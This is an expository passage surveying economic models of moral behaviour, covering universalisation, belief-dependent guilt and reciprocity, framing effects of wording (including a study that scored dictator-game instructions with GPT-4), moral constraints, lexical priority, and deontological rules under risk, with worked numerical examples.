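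Alger and Weibull's followers use the same device for games with unequal roles. They imagine players choosing a complete plan before they know whether they will be proposer or responder. This suits experiments that assign roles by lot. It is less plausible for a landlord who has never been a tenant, although Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe argue that people who know their role can still imagine having the other one. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which people behaved more generously when their attention was drawn to the possibility of having either role. Estimates of k from such experiments may therefore be too high for situations in which people already know their role.

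The rule also depends on how one describes the act. A woman who flies to visit her sick father can ask what would happen if everyone flew, or if everyone flew when a parent was ill, and the answers differ greatly. A modeller settles the description by listing the available strategies. In Fosgerau and Weibull's model, consumers universalise a rule that takes account of how much each person values the product. If they universalised the act of buying alone, they would have to count the damage from purchases that the buyers would not want to make.

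Kant might not have recognised homo moralis as his own idea. His test concerns what one can will as a universal law, whereas homo moralis looks for the rule that would give her the highest payoff if everyone followed it, and abandons that rule if selfishness would raise her payoff enough. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann add that Kant thought moral requirements must come from a person's own will. A player with an inherited k never decides whether to be moral. In their alternative model, players choose a principle along with an act, and may randomise between selfishness and universalising. In a public-goods game, cooperation then rises as contributions become more productive, and there is no k to estimate. But the model leaves out the differences between people that van Leeuwen and Alger measured.

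Another difficulty is that all the payoffs in these applications are money or material benefits. Homo moralis can distinguish between two acts that lead to the same payments, since she also considers what would have happened if others had copied her. But Capraro and colleagues point out that if payoffs are money, her preferences cannot explain why dictators are less generous when they can also take money, or why people's choices depend on labels. Adding an option or changing a label does not change what the existing acts would pay if everyone chose them.

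The same goes for honesty. Like Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's derived norm, homo moralis favours a lie that leaves both players with more money. It does so at every value of k, because lying earns more both in the case at hand and if everyone did it. The modeller could avoid this by letting π include something other than money, but would then have to say what.

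## Beliefs, intentions and the words that describe an act

Utility may depend on beliefs as well as money. A traveller who will never see her taxi driver again may tip $5 in one country and $2 in another because she thinks each driver expects that amount. Utility may also depend on the words that describe an act. Someone who feels free not to "give" may balk at "stealing", even when both descriptions apply to the same division of money.

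### Games in which beliefs matter

In 1989 John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti defined psychological games, in which a player's utility depends on beliefs as well as what everyone does. The beliefs may concern what others will do, what others expect the player to do, and so on without limit. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg extended the theory in 2009, partly to cover games in which people revise their beliefs during play.

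Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, use tipping as their first example. The traveller's utility from tipping t dollars is

M − t − θ × max(τ − t, 0)

where M is the money in her wallet, τ is the tip the driver expects, and θ is how much it bothers her to fall a dollar short. Suppose she has $20, θ is 1.5 and the driver expects $5. Tipping nothing is worth 20 − 7.5 = 12.5 and tipping $5 is worth 15, so she tips $5. If she thought he expected $2, she would tip $2. With a θ below 1 she would tip nothing, and might prefer a driver who expected nothing.

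Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, showed that a model cannot always leave beliefs out and give each combination of acts a suitable number, though that would be simpler. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose between the opera and a boxing match. If both go to the opera, Ann gets $1 and Ben gets 50 cents. If both go to the boxing match, Ann gets 50 cents and Ben gets $1. If they go to different events, they get nothing.

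Ann expects Ben to go to the boxing. If she thinks he expects her there too, she has nothing to resent and goes to the boxing. But suppose she thinks he expects her at the opera and is giving up 50 cents to cost her a dollar by staying away. If that makes her angry enough, she will go to the opera to spite him. Ben does the same thing in both cases, yet Ann strictly prefers the boxing in the first and the opera in the second. No function of their acts alone can produce both preferences, even if it assigns moral value to the acts.

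### Kindness depends on the alternatives

Rabin's players want to help people who are kind to them and hurt people who are unkind. To measure kindness, Rabin compares what a person gives with what she could have given:

kindness = (what the other person gets − equitable payoff) / (the most they could have got − the least)

The equitable payoff is halfway between the highest and lowest amounts she could have given, leaving out options that would have been worse for both of them.

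Suppose a proposer must choose between an 8–2 split, which gives the responder $2, and a 5–5 split, and expects the responder to accept either. The responder's equitable payoff is $3.50, so the kindness of the 8–2 offer is (2 − 3.5)/(5 − 2) = −0.5. If the only alternative had been to keep all $10, the equitable payoff would be $1 and the same offer would have a kindness of +0.5.

Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this idea in 2003 by changing the alternative to an 8–2 offer.

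| Alternative to 8–2 | Kindness of 8–2 in Rabin's formula | Responders who rejected 8–2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | −0.5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | −0.5 | 27% |
| None | 0 | 18% |
| 10–0 | +0.5 | 9% |

A payoff-based function predicts the same rejection rate in every row, because accepting always leaves the responder with $2 and the proposer with $8. The actual rates differ, so intentions matter, but the formula does not capture them exactly. Under the formula, the 8–2 offer is equally unkind in the first two rows, yet responders rejected it less often when the alternative would have left the proposer with only $2. And 18% rejected the offer even when the proposer had no choice, which fits a dislike of inequality better than a wish to punish.

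Rabin's model covers games in which both players move at once. Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger adapted it in 2004 to games in which people take turns. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's account of their version, utility is

own money + θ × (own kindness) × (other's kindness)

with kindness in dollars above or below the midpoint. An 8–2 offer instead of 5–5 has a kindness of 2 − 3.5 = −1.5. The responder can leave the proposer with $8 or with nothing, so accepting has a kindness of 4 and rejecting has a kindness of −4. Accepting is then worth 2 − 6θ and rejecting is worth 6θ, so he rejects if θ is above 1/6. If the alternative was 10–0, the offer has a kindness of +1, and he accepts whatever his θ.

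Midpoints can also be misleading. If the proposer has a third option, a bomb that costs each player $100, the midpoint drops to −$47.50 and the 8–2 offer looks generous. Rabin's model and Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's both avoid this by excluding options that hurt everybody, but theorists still disagree about exactly which options to exclude.

Reciprocity also explains why people in a prisoner's dilemma tend to match what they expect from the other player. If both expect cooperation, each sees the other giving up money to help and wants to return the favour, but if both expect defection, neither has a favour to return. Rabin therefore finds two equilibria, which a fixed weight on the other player's money cannot produce in the game described earlier. The cooperative equilibrium disappears when the sums of money are large enough, because the kindness terms have upper and lower limits. Rabin's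 player also defects if the rules force the other player to cooperate, because forced cooperation is not a favour.

### Guilt and promises

The tipping formula describes guilt aversion, a dislike of giving people less than they expected. It predicts that trusting someone can lead them to reward the trust. Suppose a first player can end a game with $5 for each player or trust the second player, who then either shares, so that both get $10, or takes $14 and leaves the first with nothing. If the first player expected to earn e dollars, taking the $14 is worth 14 − θe to the second player and sharing is worth 10, so the second player shares if θe is above 4.

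A first player who cares only about money trusts only if she expects at least $5. A second player who realises this will share if θ is above 0.8. A promise to share can raise her expectation, e. If e rises to $8, a θ above 0.5 is enough. Breaking the promise costs the second player no money, but he may keep it because the first player believed it.

Gary Charness and Dufwenberg tested a similar game in 2006. When second players could send a message beforehand, 67% chose the cooperative act, compared with 44% when they could not. Those who cooperated also thought their partners expected more of them, as guilt aversion predicts.

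But generous people may assume that everyone expects generosity. In 2010 Tore Ellingsen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking recipients what they expected and telling the dictator, the person who decided how much to give. The link between expectations and generosity almost disappeared. In 2015 Kiryl Khalmetski, Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner gave a possible explanation, which is that opposite reactions can cancel out in the average. Some of their dictators gave more when recipients expected more, while others gave less, perhaps because they enjoyed giving a pleasant surprise.

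Promises may also matter for their own sake. In an experiment Christoph Vanberg published in 2008, some people switched partners after exchanging messages. People were more likely to keep a promise they had made themselves than one their new partner had received from someone else, even when the partner's expectations were equally high. Breaking one's word therefore seems to matter separately from disappointing someone, and guilt aversion covers only the disappointment.

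The guilt account also needs a limit on which expectations count. A driver who expects everything in the traveller's wallet is more likely to annoy her than to make her feel guilty. Reciprocity can even reverse the effect of expectations. The more certain the first player was that the second would share, the less of a favour she did by trusting, because she expected the second player to end up with $10 instead of $14. Her certainty therefore gives the second player more reason to share out of guilt but less reason to share out of reciprocity.

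Anger depends on expectations too. In a model by Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Alec Smith, a player's frustration is the gap between what she expected to earn and the most she can still get. A responder who expected $5 and gets an offer of $2 has a frustration of $3, while one who expected $2 has none. Frustrated players want to hurt whoever they blame. Depending on the version of the model, they blame everyone, people whose acts contributed to the loss, or only people who meant to cause it.

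Even then, these players calculate correctly and choose the best way to satisfy their feelings. *Psychological game theory* (2022), a statement from Bocconi University, acknowledges that anger and anxiety can impair reasoning and that the theory does not yet model this effect. Modellers must also choose which emotions to include, and according to *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, the general framework provides little guidance on how to represent any particular motive.

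### What a label changes

In 2004 Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma that had the same payments but was given one of two names. About two thirds cooperated in the first round of the "Community Game", compared with about one third in the "Wall Street Game".

Labels for single acts can matter as well. Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues (2017) told some ultimatum responders that they could "reject the proposer's offer" and others that they could "reduce the proposer's payoff". The consequences were the same, but responders turned down low offers more often when the option was described as rejecting the offer. People had more moral qualms about reducing somebody's payoff than about rejecting an offer. When researchers use rejections to estimate how much someone dislikes inequality, the wording of the option therefore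 affects their estimate.

Valerio Capraro and Andrea Vanzo (2019) ran a dictator game with 567 people. Each dictator either kept 50 cents or let the recipient have all of it. Each version used one word, either "boosting", "giving" or "donating" for giving up the money, or "demanding", "taking" or "stealing" for keeping it. Choices varied with the word. For instance, fewer dictators gave up the money when this was called "boosting" than when it was called "donating". Capraro and colleagues report that differences in what people thought morally right could explain the pattern.

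Changing the instructions from giving to taking, a milder switch, has usually not made people more generous. Swope and colleagues (2008), like Krupka and Weber, found an increase, but Eckel and Grossman (1996), Dreber and colleagues (2013), Halvorsen (2015) and Hauge and colleagues (2016) did not. An experimenter who changes "give" to "take" usually also changes who holds the money at the start, so even the experiments that found an increase do not isolate the effect of the word.

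A label might change what people want, or only what they expect others to do. In 2012 Ellingsen and colleagues compared a "Community Game" with a "Stock Market Game" and again found more cooperation under the first name. The difference vanished when only one of the two players had a choice, and also when the players moved one after the other. If the word "community" had made people want to cooperate, it should have raised cooperation in those versions too. The name seems to have changed what each player expected from the other. Dreber and colleagues' three experiments fit this explanation, since framing had no effect on dictators, who don't need to predict anyone's choice.

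This account does not explain the choices of Capraro and Vanzo's dictators, who also had nobody else's choice to predict. "Steal" and "donate" are much more loaded than "take" and "give", and they describe the act rather than the situation. A game's name may therefore affect choices mostly through beliefs about what others will do, and a strong moral verb through the person's judgement of what she is doing.

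### Utility over descriptions

Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Language-based Games*, combine beliefs and descriptions in one framework. They start with a language, which is a set of statements such as "Alice defects" and "Bob is sure that Alice will defect". A situation is a complete and consistent description of the world in that language. Each player's utility function assigns a number to every situation, so players can prefer one state of the world to another only if the language can express the difference.

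If the language mentions only what players do, the game is an ordinary one. If it also includes exact probabilities for what they believe about one another's acts, the game is a psychological game. The language can also be less precise. For example, a shopper who thinks of prices in bands of $10 sees no difference between $300 and $301, but does see one between $299 and $300.

One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which players resent low expectations. If Bob is sure that Alice will defect, she would rather prove him wrong, so her utility from defecting is −1 whatever he does. Otherwise, her utility is the money she receives in the game described earlier.

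| Alice's choice | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, when Bob is not sure she will | 5 | 1 |
| Defect, when Bob is sure she will | −1 | −1 |

Bob feels the same way about Alice's expectations of him. This game has no Nash equilibrium, even if the players can randomise. In an equilibrium, each player does what is best given correct beliefs about the other. If Alice always defects, Bob is certain that she will, so defecting is worth −1 to her and she would do better to cooperate. If she sometimes cooperates, even once in a thousand times, Bob can't be certain that she will defect, so defecting is better for her than cooperating whatever he does, and she should never cooperate.

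The difficulty comes from a jump in Alice's utility. Defecting is worth −1 to her when Bob is 100% certain of it and at least 1 when he is 99.9% certain. John Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium relies on expected utility changing smoothly. There is an equilibrium if Alice's indignation grows with Bob's confidence. Let q be the probability he puts on her defecting, and suppose defecting lowers her utility by 6q. If Bob also defects with probability q, she gains 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q in money by defecting. The gain equals the loss when q is 2/7, so each player cooperates about 71% of the time.

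Bjorndahl and colleagues keep the jump and use a weaker standard. A choice is rationalizable if it is best under some set of beliefs that includes the belief that the other players are rational, that they believe the same of her, and so on. They prove that a rationalizable choice exists whenever utility depends on a finite list of statements. In the indignation game, however, both of Alice's choices are rationalizable. She can reasonably cooperate if she thinks that Bob is sure she will defect, and defect if she thinks he isn't, so the theory rules out neither choice until somebody measures her beliefs.

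To apply the framework to labels, the modeller has to treat different descriptions of the same act as separate statements, or use a different language for each set of instructions. For example, "Alice steals the 50 cents" and "Alice doesn't give the 50 cents" may describe the same act. If they are equivalent in the language, every complete description contains both or neither, so utility cannot depend on which one Alice reads. The modeller must also specify how much worse stealing is than not giving, because the theory does not supply that number.

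### Scoring the words

Sentiment analysis, which uses software to rate how positive or negative a text is, might supply it, but an early attempt did badly. Capraro describes a pilot study that compared scores from SentiWordNet, a sentiment dictionary, with the ratings of 567 Americans for the six dictator-game words. The dictionary scored both "give" and "take" as exactly neutral, while people rated "give" as clearly positive and "take" as clearly negative.

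Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4 the instructions for 61 versions of the dictator game, collected from 12 articles. For each version, they asked it to guess how 1,000 people in the country concerned would rate three acts from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). Its guesses averaged 2.60 for giving nothing, 5.23 for giving half and 5.37 for giving everything.

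From these ratings they calculated a sentiment gap, which measures how much better generosity sounds than selfishness. If giving half sounds at least as good as giving everything, the gap is

rating of half − rating of nothing

since giving everything would then cost more without sounding any better. Otherwise, the gap is the average rating of the two generous acts minus the rating of giving nothing.

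In one experiment's version about giving, giving nothing was rated 4.50, giving half 6.00 and giving everything 5.25. In the matching version about taking, taking everything was rated 2.50, taking half 3.50 and taking nothing 5.50. The ratings varied more in the taking version, where taking half or everything sounded bad and leaving it all sounded good.

Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues estimated the relationship between the gap and generosity within each study, then pooled the results. The pooled effect was 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.13). If this is read as a slope, each extra point in the gap is associated with about 8 percentage points more generous behaviour. Three variations on the prompt gave estimates of 0.08 or 0.09.

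The result is early evidence that wording has a measurable effect, but ten of the 12 articles came out before GPT-4, so its training data may have included their findings. The pooled slope also hides some misses. The table compares the dictionary, the human ratings and GPT-4 on Capraro and Vanzo's six words.

| Word | SentiWordNet (−1 to 1) | People's rating (−1 to 1) | GPT-4: keeping the money (1 to 7) | GPT-4: giving it up (1 to 7) |
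|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donate | 0.625 | 0.355 | 3.25 | 5.75 |
| Give | 0 | 0.325 | 2.75 | 5.75 |
| Boost | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 5.75 |
| Take | 0 | −0.315 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| Demand | −0.25 | −0.34 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| Steal | −0.5 | −0.49 | 1.50 | 6.50 |

GPT-4 rated the "donate" and "boost" versions identically, so its scores predict equal generosity in both, but people were more generous in one than in the other. The scores also predict differences where Dreber and colleagues found no effect of the wording. In one of their comparisons, switching from giving to taking lowers the gap from 3.65 to 2.75, which with a slope of 0.08 predicts a drop in generosity of about 7 percentage points.

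Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, and they may judge context better, but the evidence has lagged behind. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a review from March 2026, still cites the same 61 versions.

A single positive-to-negative scale may also be too crude. In Capraro's LENS model, language triggers emotions and suggests norms, which together determine the strategy a person chooses. Some evidence supports treating emotions separately. In a 2018 experiment by Daphna Motro and colleagues, people who recalled being angry became more likely to lie, while people who recalled feeling guilty became more honest, although both emotions are unpleasant. So far the LENS model is only a diagram of influences and does not predict what someone will do when an emotion and a norm favour different acts.

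### Prediction or restatement

If researchers infer the value of a word from people's choices, a utility function over words only restates those choices. Suppose that more people give when keeping the money is called "stealing". Researchers can always model this as a penalty on the word "steal", but the penalty doesn't predict how people would respond to "pocketing" or "helping yourself", or how "steal" would affect an ultimatum game.

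Ratings from people who never play the game avoid this circularity, as they do for norms. GPT-4's scores are in effect guesses at such ratings. Their main advantage is that a researcher can calculate them for new instructions in minutes, before anyone has played. In a demanding test, researchers would publish predicted rates for wordings that no experiment had used, then run the games. They would also apply the slope from dictator games to cooperation or honesty without re-estimating it.

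Even a function that passed such a test might not measure moral concern. Personality research by Isabel Thielmann and others describes people high in honesty-humility as fair and reluctant to exploit others. Ścigała and colleagues (2022) found that such people could be led to accept a bribe when the experimenters called it a "cooperation act". In another 2022 experiment, many recipients who could choose the wording of the dictator's instructions picked wording likely to earn them more. A utility function with a bonus for nice-sounding acts fits the behaviour of someone who took the bribe, but she may have been trying to do right and would have refused if she had seen through the label.

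## Moral rules as limits on choice

In most of the models described so far, a large enough payment always outweighs moral considerations. Someone who says she would never take a bribe, whatever the sum, seems instead to have ruled the bribe out before comparing any sums. The standard way to rule out options in economics is with a constraint. A shopper's budget removes the baskets she can't afford, and her preferences then rank the rest. A moral rule could remove options in the same way, except that people can break moral rules but can't spend money they don't have.

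*Modeling exogenous moral norms* (Tippit, 2014) compares several attempts to model moral rules formally. The least strict only make a forbidden act less attractive.

### A value for the act itself

Joseph Heath suggested in 2008 that people have principles about acts as well as desires about outcomes. In Heath's formula, the value of an act is

v(a) = n(a) + p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + …

where n(a) is how appropriate the act is and the rest is its expected utility. In Heath's example, each of three acts has three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%.

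| Act | Utility (20%) | Utility (30%) | Utility (50%) | Expected utility | Appropriateness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 13.2 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 10 | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 |

Act C has the best expected outcome, but adding appropriateness reverses the order and makes A the best choice. C is still available, though. If its best outcome were worth 26 instead of 10, its total would be 13.8 and the person would choose it.

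Heath also describes moral choice as pruning a decision tree. A person first cuts off the impossible branches, then the forbidden ones, and finally picks the remaining branch with the best prospects. This isn't equivalent to the formula. If C is forbidden and the other two acts are merely permitted, the person picks B, because B has a higher expected utility than A. Once C has been pruned, the person won't choose it however much its outcomes improve.

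### Limits that people can break

Timur Kuran's 1998 model has constraints that people can break at the price of a guilty conscience. A person's total utility is

U(x) = I(x) + M(x)

where I(x) is what she gets from option x apart from morality. M(x) is zero if x meets all her moral minimums and negative if it doesn't.

Suppose a man thinks he owes his children at least 30 hours a week and his mother at least 20. With 60 free hours, he can meet both obligations. If his job then takes up 15 of those hours, he can't. Kuran calls this "moral overload". It can arise when a person's options shrink or when his standards rise.

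If the man feels one unit of guilt for each missing hour, he will feel at least 5 units whatever he does. He feels the same guilt whether he gives too little time to his mother or to his children, so guilt doesn't explain which he chooses. An economist who watched only his choices could therefore miss the guilt, though he is worse off than a man with the same schedule and lower standards.

Even a person with enough time may fall short of the minimum because he prefers to do something else and accepts the guilt. He feels no guilt for doing more than the minimum, whereas in Brekke and colleagues' model doing more damages a person's self-image.

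If guilt is added to the rest of utility as a separate term, everyone with the same conscience will break a rule for roughly the same amount of money. Richard Dowell, Robert Goldfarb and William Griffith instead multiplied the utility of a person's goods by a number that falls as her conduct gets worse, so guilt reduces the utility of everything she has, including what she earned honestly. If committing fraud halves this number and utility is otherwise just dollars, someone with $1,000 will commit fraud only for more than another $1,000, while someone with $100,000 will need more than another $100,000.

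David Rose (2011) distinguishes guilt about harming people from guilt about the act itself. Someone who cheats on her taxes by $1,000 in a country of 10 million people costs each of them a hundredth of a cent. Rose argues that sympathy for victims fades when the harm is spread across so many people, so large economies depend on people who think cheating is wrong in itself. But the total loss is still $1,000, so the argument works only if people respond to the loss per victim rather than the total.

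### Clearing a bar

Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina (2010) wanted cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to evaluate policies, to respect moral constraints. In one version of their rule, an act is permissible only if T is positive, where

T = B − K₂·C − K₁

B is the act's benefit and C is its cost. K₂ makes harm count for more than an equal benefit, and K₁ is a fixed amount that the benefit must also cover. The table applies the rule to an act with a benefit of 100 and a cost of 40.

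| K₂ | K₁ | T | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | Permitted, as in plain cost-benefit analysis |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | Permitted |
| 1 | 50 | 10 | Permitted |
| 2 | 50 | −30 | Forbidden |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | −999,940 | Forbidden in any realistic case |

A K₂ of 2 alone still allows someone to do a tiny harm for a slightly larger benefit, such as a harm of 2 for a benefit of 5. A K₁ of 50 rules that out, because no benefit below 50 can justify breaking the rule. A very high K₁ is in effect an absolute ban, although a benefit above 1,000,040 would still override the ban in the table.

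A moral threshold differs from a moral weight because it stops affecting the choice once an act has met it. Suppose a government can also choose a harmless policy with a net benefit of 30, K₂ is 1 and K₁ is 50. The harmful act has a net benefit of 60, so it exceeds the threshold by 10 and is permitted. If ordinary cost-benefit analysis then decides between the permitted options, the government chooses the harmful act because 60 is more than 30. If the 50 were instead a moral weight subtracted from the harmful act's net benefit, that act would score only 10 and the government would choose the harmless policy.

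Zamir and Medina allow for exceptions, in which a permitted act gives way to one that is morally better in kind. They also let the threshold for justifying a harmful act depend on the type of benefit. For example, a government might count lives saved but not money saved.

### Why a rule-follower may avoid the facts

Rabin's *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (1995) compares a person who weighs harm with one who obeys a rule about it. The two can behave identically until one of them has a chance to learn more.

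Suppose a woman enjoys grapes but worries that the growers exploit their workers. Her enjoyment is worth v, she counts exploitation as a harm of 1, and she thinks the probability of exploitation is q. If she subtracts the expected harm, eating grapes is worth v − q, so she eats them whenever q is no greater than v. A second woman gets the full v from eating grapes but follows a rule that forbids eating them when q is above a limit. If that limit equals v, the two women make the same choice at every value of q.

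Let v be 0.4 and q be 0.3, so that both women eat grapes. Someone then offers to tell them the truth for free, with a 70% chance that the news is good. The woman who weighs harm accepts, because her expected utility would rise from 0.1 to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The rule-follower's expected utility would fall from 0.4 to 0.28, so she declines and goes on eating grapes, with a 30% chance of contributing to exploitation.

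If q is 0.6, both women abstain unless they learn more. The rule-follower now wants information, but only enough to reassure her. Her ideal adviser would confirm the exploitation a third of the time and otherwise lower her estimate to exactly 0.4. She could then eat grapes two thirds of the time, compared with 40% if she always learned the truth. Rabin proved that whatever information is available, and whatever it costs, the rule-follower is at least as likely to cause harm as her counterpart.

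The difference matters for warning labels. The woman who weighs harm learns nothing new from a prominent label that repeats freely available facts, since she has already looked them up. But the label can change what the rule-follower does, because she can no longer avoid knowing the facts.

Rabin's model fits the experiments described earlier, in which many people avoided free information about the effects of their choices. But it assumes that the rule limits eating grapes without requiring anyone to find out about them. A woman who also felt obliged to find out would behave like the one who weighs harm. People seem to differ on this. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* reports experiments with over 9,000 participants, in which more than 40% preferred conditions that made self-serving beliefs easier to hold, even at a cost. Another 30% preferred conditions that made such beliefs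 harder to hold, which Rabin's rule-follower has no reason to do.

### Putting one consideration first

Removing every forbidden option is the strictest way to model a rule, but it gives no answer when all the options are forbidden. Lexical priority avoids this problem by ranking forbidden options too. A person who gives honesty lexical priority first compares options by how dishonest they are, and considers money only to break ties. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

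An ordinary utility function can represent this ranking as long as nothing is uncertain. Suppose m dollars have a utility of m/(m + 1) if the woman lies and 1 + m/(m + 1) if she tells the truth. Lying for a million dollars then has a utility slightly below 1, which is the utility of telling the truth for nothing. Since the utility of lying stays below 1 for any sum, no amount of money can compensate her for breaking the rule.

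Risk is what causes the trouble. Consider these three outcomes:

- A: she tells the truth and gets $10;
- B: she tells the truth and gets nothing;
- C: she lies and gets $10.

She ranks A above B and B above C, so under von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom some lottery between A and C should be as good as B. But she ranks any lottery that might yield C below B, however small the chance, because it might involve lying. If the chance is zero, she gets A, which she ranks above B. No lottery is as good as B, so her preferences violate continuity. The utilities above wrongly imply that a lottery with a 91% chance of lying is as good as B.

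No function that gives each option a single real number can represent her ranking, whether or not it is an expected utility. Suppose each option has some chance of lying and pays between nothing and $10. Each possible chance of lying needs its own stretch of the number line to hold the different sums of money, and the stretches can't overlap. Each stretch contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as probabilities between 0 and 1. But there are too few fractions, because they can be numbered one by one and there are too many probabilities to number that way.

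Giving the forbidden outcome a utility of minus infinity fails to distinguish between large and small risks of that outcome. Martin Smith shows this in *How to Model Lexical Priority* with the example of a doctor choosing between three drugs. All three cure a fatal disease, but their chances of killing the patient are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. The doctor should obviously choose the safest. Yet each drug has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the theory ranks them as equally good.

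The solution is to give each outcome a list of numbers instead of one. If a death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1), the riskiest drug has an expected utility of (−0.2, 0) and the next riskiest has (−0.01, 0). The doctor compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break ties, so he chooses the safest drug. A list of utilities compared this way can always represent the preferences of a person who violates continuity but satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms.

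### Refusing to trade

Psychologists call things that people say they would not trade for money "sacred values" or "protected values". In a 2000 study, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a boy's liver transplant or on the hospital's other needs. Participants were outraged if he chose the other needs. They also thought worse of him if he saved the boy after long thought than if he did so at once. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him if he took a long time to decide.

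People therefore seem to object to the comparison itself, not only to the wrong result. Lexical priority explains why the boy should come before the money, but it does not explain why thinking about the choice is wrong. The participants were judging someone else, so they gave up nothing themselves.

Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007) asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that would require them to compromise over land or rights. Among people who considered the land or rights sacred, adding material benefits to a deal increased anger and support for violence, while a symbolic concession from the other side reduced both. This is hard to reconcile with either weighing or lexical priority. Under weighing, adding money should make a deal better, and under lexical priority, where money only breaks ties, adding it should never make a deal worse. The payment may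 make people see a painful compromise as a sale.

Gregory Berns and colleagues (2012) offered participants up to $100 in real money to sign statements that contradicted their own views. Participants refused to sign some of the statements even for $100. Someone willing to sign for $10,000 would have refused too, so experiments of this kind can show that a person's price is high but not that the person has no price.

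Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found signs that many moral rules that people call absolute are weaker than they sound. People who said that no benefit could justify a certain kind of harm often accepted it if it was small or unlikely enough. Asking them to think of counterexamples also weakened their commitment. They may have been exaggerating when they said "never", or they may have meant a rule against knowingly causing the harm, which doesn't settle what to do about a small chance of causing it.

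### A ban when harm is uncertain

Suppose someone believes it is always wrong to punish an innocent person. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how she should treat a defendant who is probably guilty. If she forbids punishment whenever there is any chance of innocence, courts can never punish anyone. If she forbids it only when the defendant is certainly innocent, the rule almost never applies. The natural compromise is to forbid punishment when the chance of innocence is above some cut-off, such as 1%. But a court system that convicts 10,000 people a year, each with slightly less than a 1% chance of being innocent, will punish almost 100 innocent people a year on average, and whoever sets it up can know this in advance.

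Lexical priority leads to the strictest of these answers. Suppose a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy has a one in 100 million chance of killing somebody. The drive has an expected utility of (−0.00000001, 0), while leaving the friend in pain has (0, −1). The drive is forbidden because its first number is lower, and it would still be forbidden if a million friends had headaches. Since nearly every act has some tiny chance of killing someone, people who gave lexical priority to avoiding deaths would hardly ever get to consider anything else.

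A cut-off would permit the drive. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that cut-offs lead to contradictions. In their example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, two skiers on separate slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A sniper can stop each skier only by shooting him. Her rule allows her to kill people who deliberately endanger others, but never those who do so innocently.

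Suppose each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and the cut-off is 10%. The sniper may shoot either skier alone. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92² = 15.4%, so she may not shoot both. If she instead judges each shot separately, she may shoot both skiers with two bullets but not with one, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

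Someone who weighs harms does not have this problem. Shooting both skiers instead of one doubles the expected number of innocent people shot, from 0.08 to 0.16, and the number of people saved, from 10 to 20, so if one shot is worth the risk, both are.

### Repairing the cut-off

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, replied that the rule protects individuals, so the cut-off should apply to the risk each person faces. Each skier faces an 8% risk of being wrongly killed, so the sniper may shoot both.

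This works for the skiers but not when several risks fall on one person. In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) describes a patient who needs three treatments. If each has an independent 8% chance of harming her, each is permissible alone, but together they carry a 22% risk of harm. Huemer also objected that applying the cut-off to individuals can favour spreading risk widely. It would permit exposing 1,000 people to a 9.9% risk each of serious harm, which would harm 99 of them on average, but not exposing one person to a 10.1% risk.

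Patrick Hawley suggested eliminating every plan with a total risk above the cut-off and then choosing among the rest. Lee-Stronach replied with the case of a doctor who must treat 30 patients. Each patient has a 90% chance of needing drug A and a 10% chance of needing drug B, and the wrong drug does harm. Giving everyone drug A has a 96% chance of harming at least one patient, and every other plan has a higher chance. With a cut-off of 95%, Hawley's method eliminates every plan, although giving everyone drug A is clearly best.

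Lee-Stronach traces the problem to rules that forbid an act regardless of the alternatives. A rule can instead depend on the alternatives, for example by requiring the option with the fewest expected violations. The doctor would then give everyone drug A, which harms three patients on average, rather than drug B, which harms 27. Lee-Stronach argues that few, if any, existing moral theories need rules that ignore the alternatives. But a rule that puts minimising expected violations before everything else would again forbid the drive to the pharmacy.

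### Ignoring tiny risks

Lee-Stronach and Martin Smith therefore combine lexical priority with permission to ignore negligible risks. If a person may ignore any outcome with a probability below one in 50 million, she may drop the fatal accident from her calculation. The drive then scores (0, 0) and beats leaving her friend with a headache. She must still prefer any number of headaches to a certain death.

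This proposal also needs a cut-off, and the result can depend on how finely a person divides up the possibilities. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* gives the example of a firefighter planning a controlled burn, which will get out of control if the weather is bad. Suppose the chance of bad weather is 5% and the firefighter may ignore any possibility with a chance below 1%. By splitting "bad weather" into ten wind speeds with a 0.5% chance each, the firefighter could ignore all of them and start the burn.

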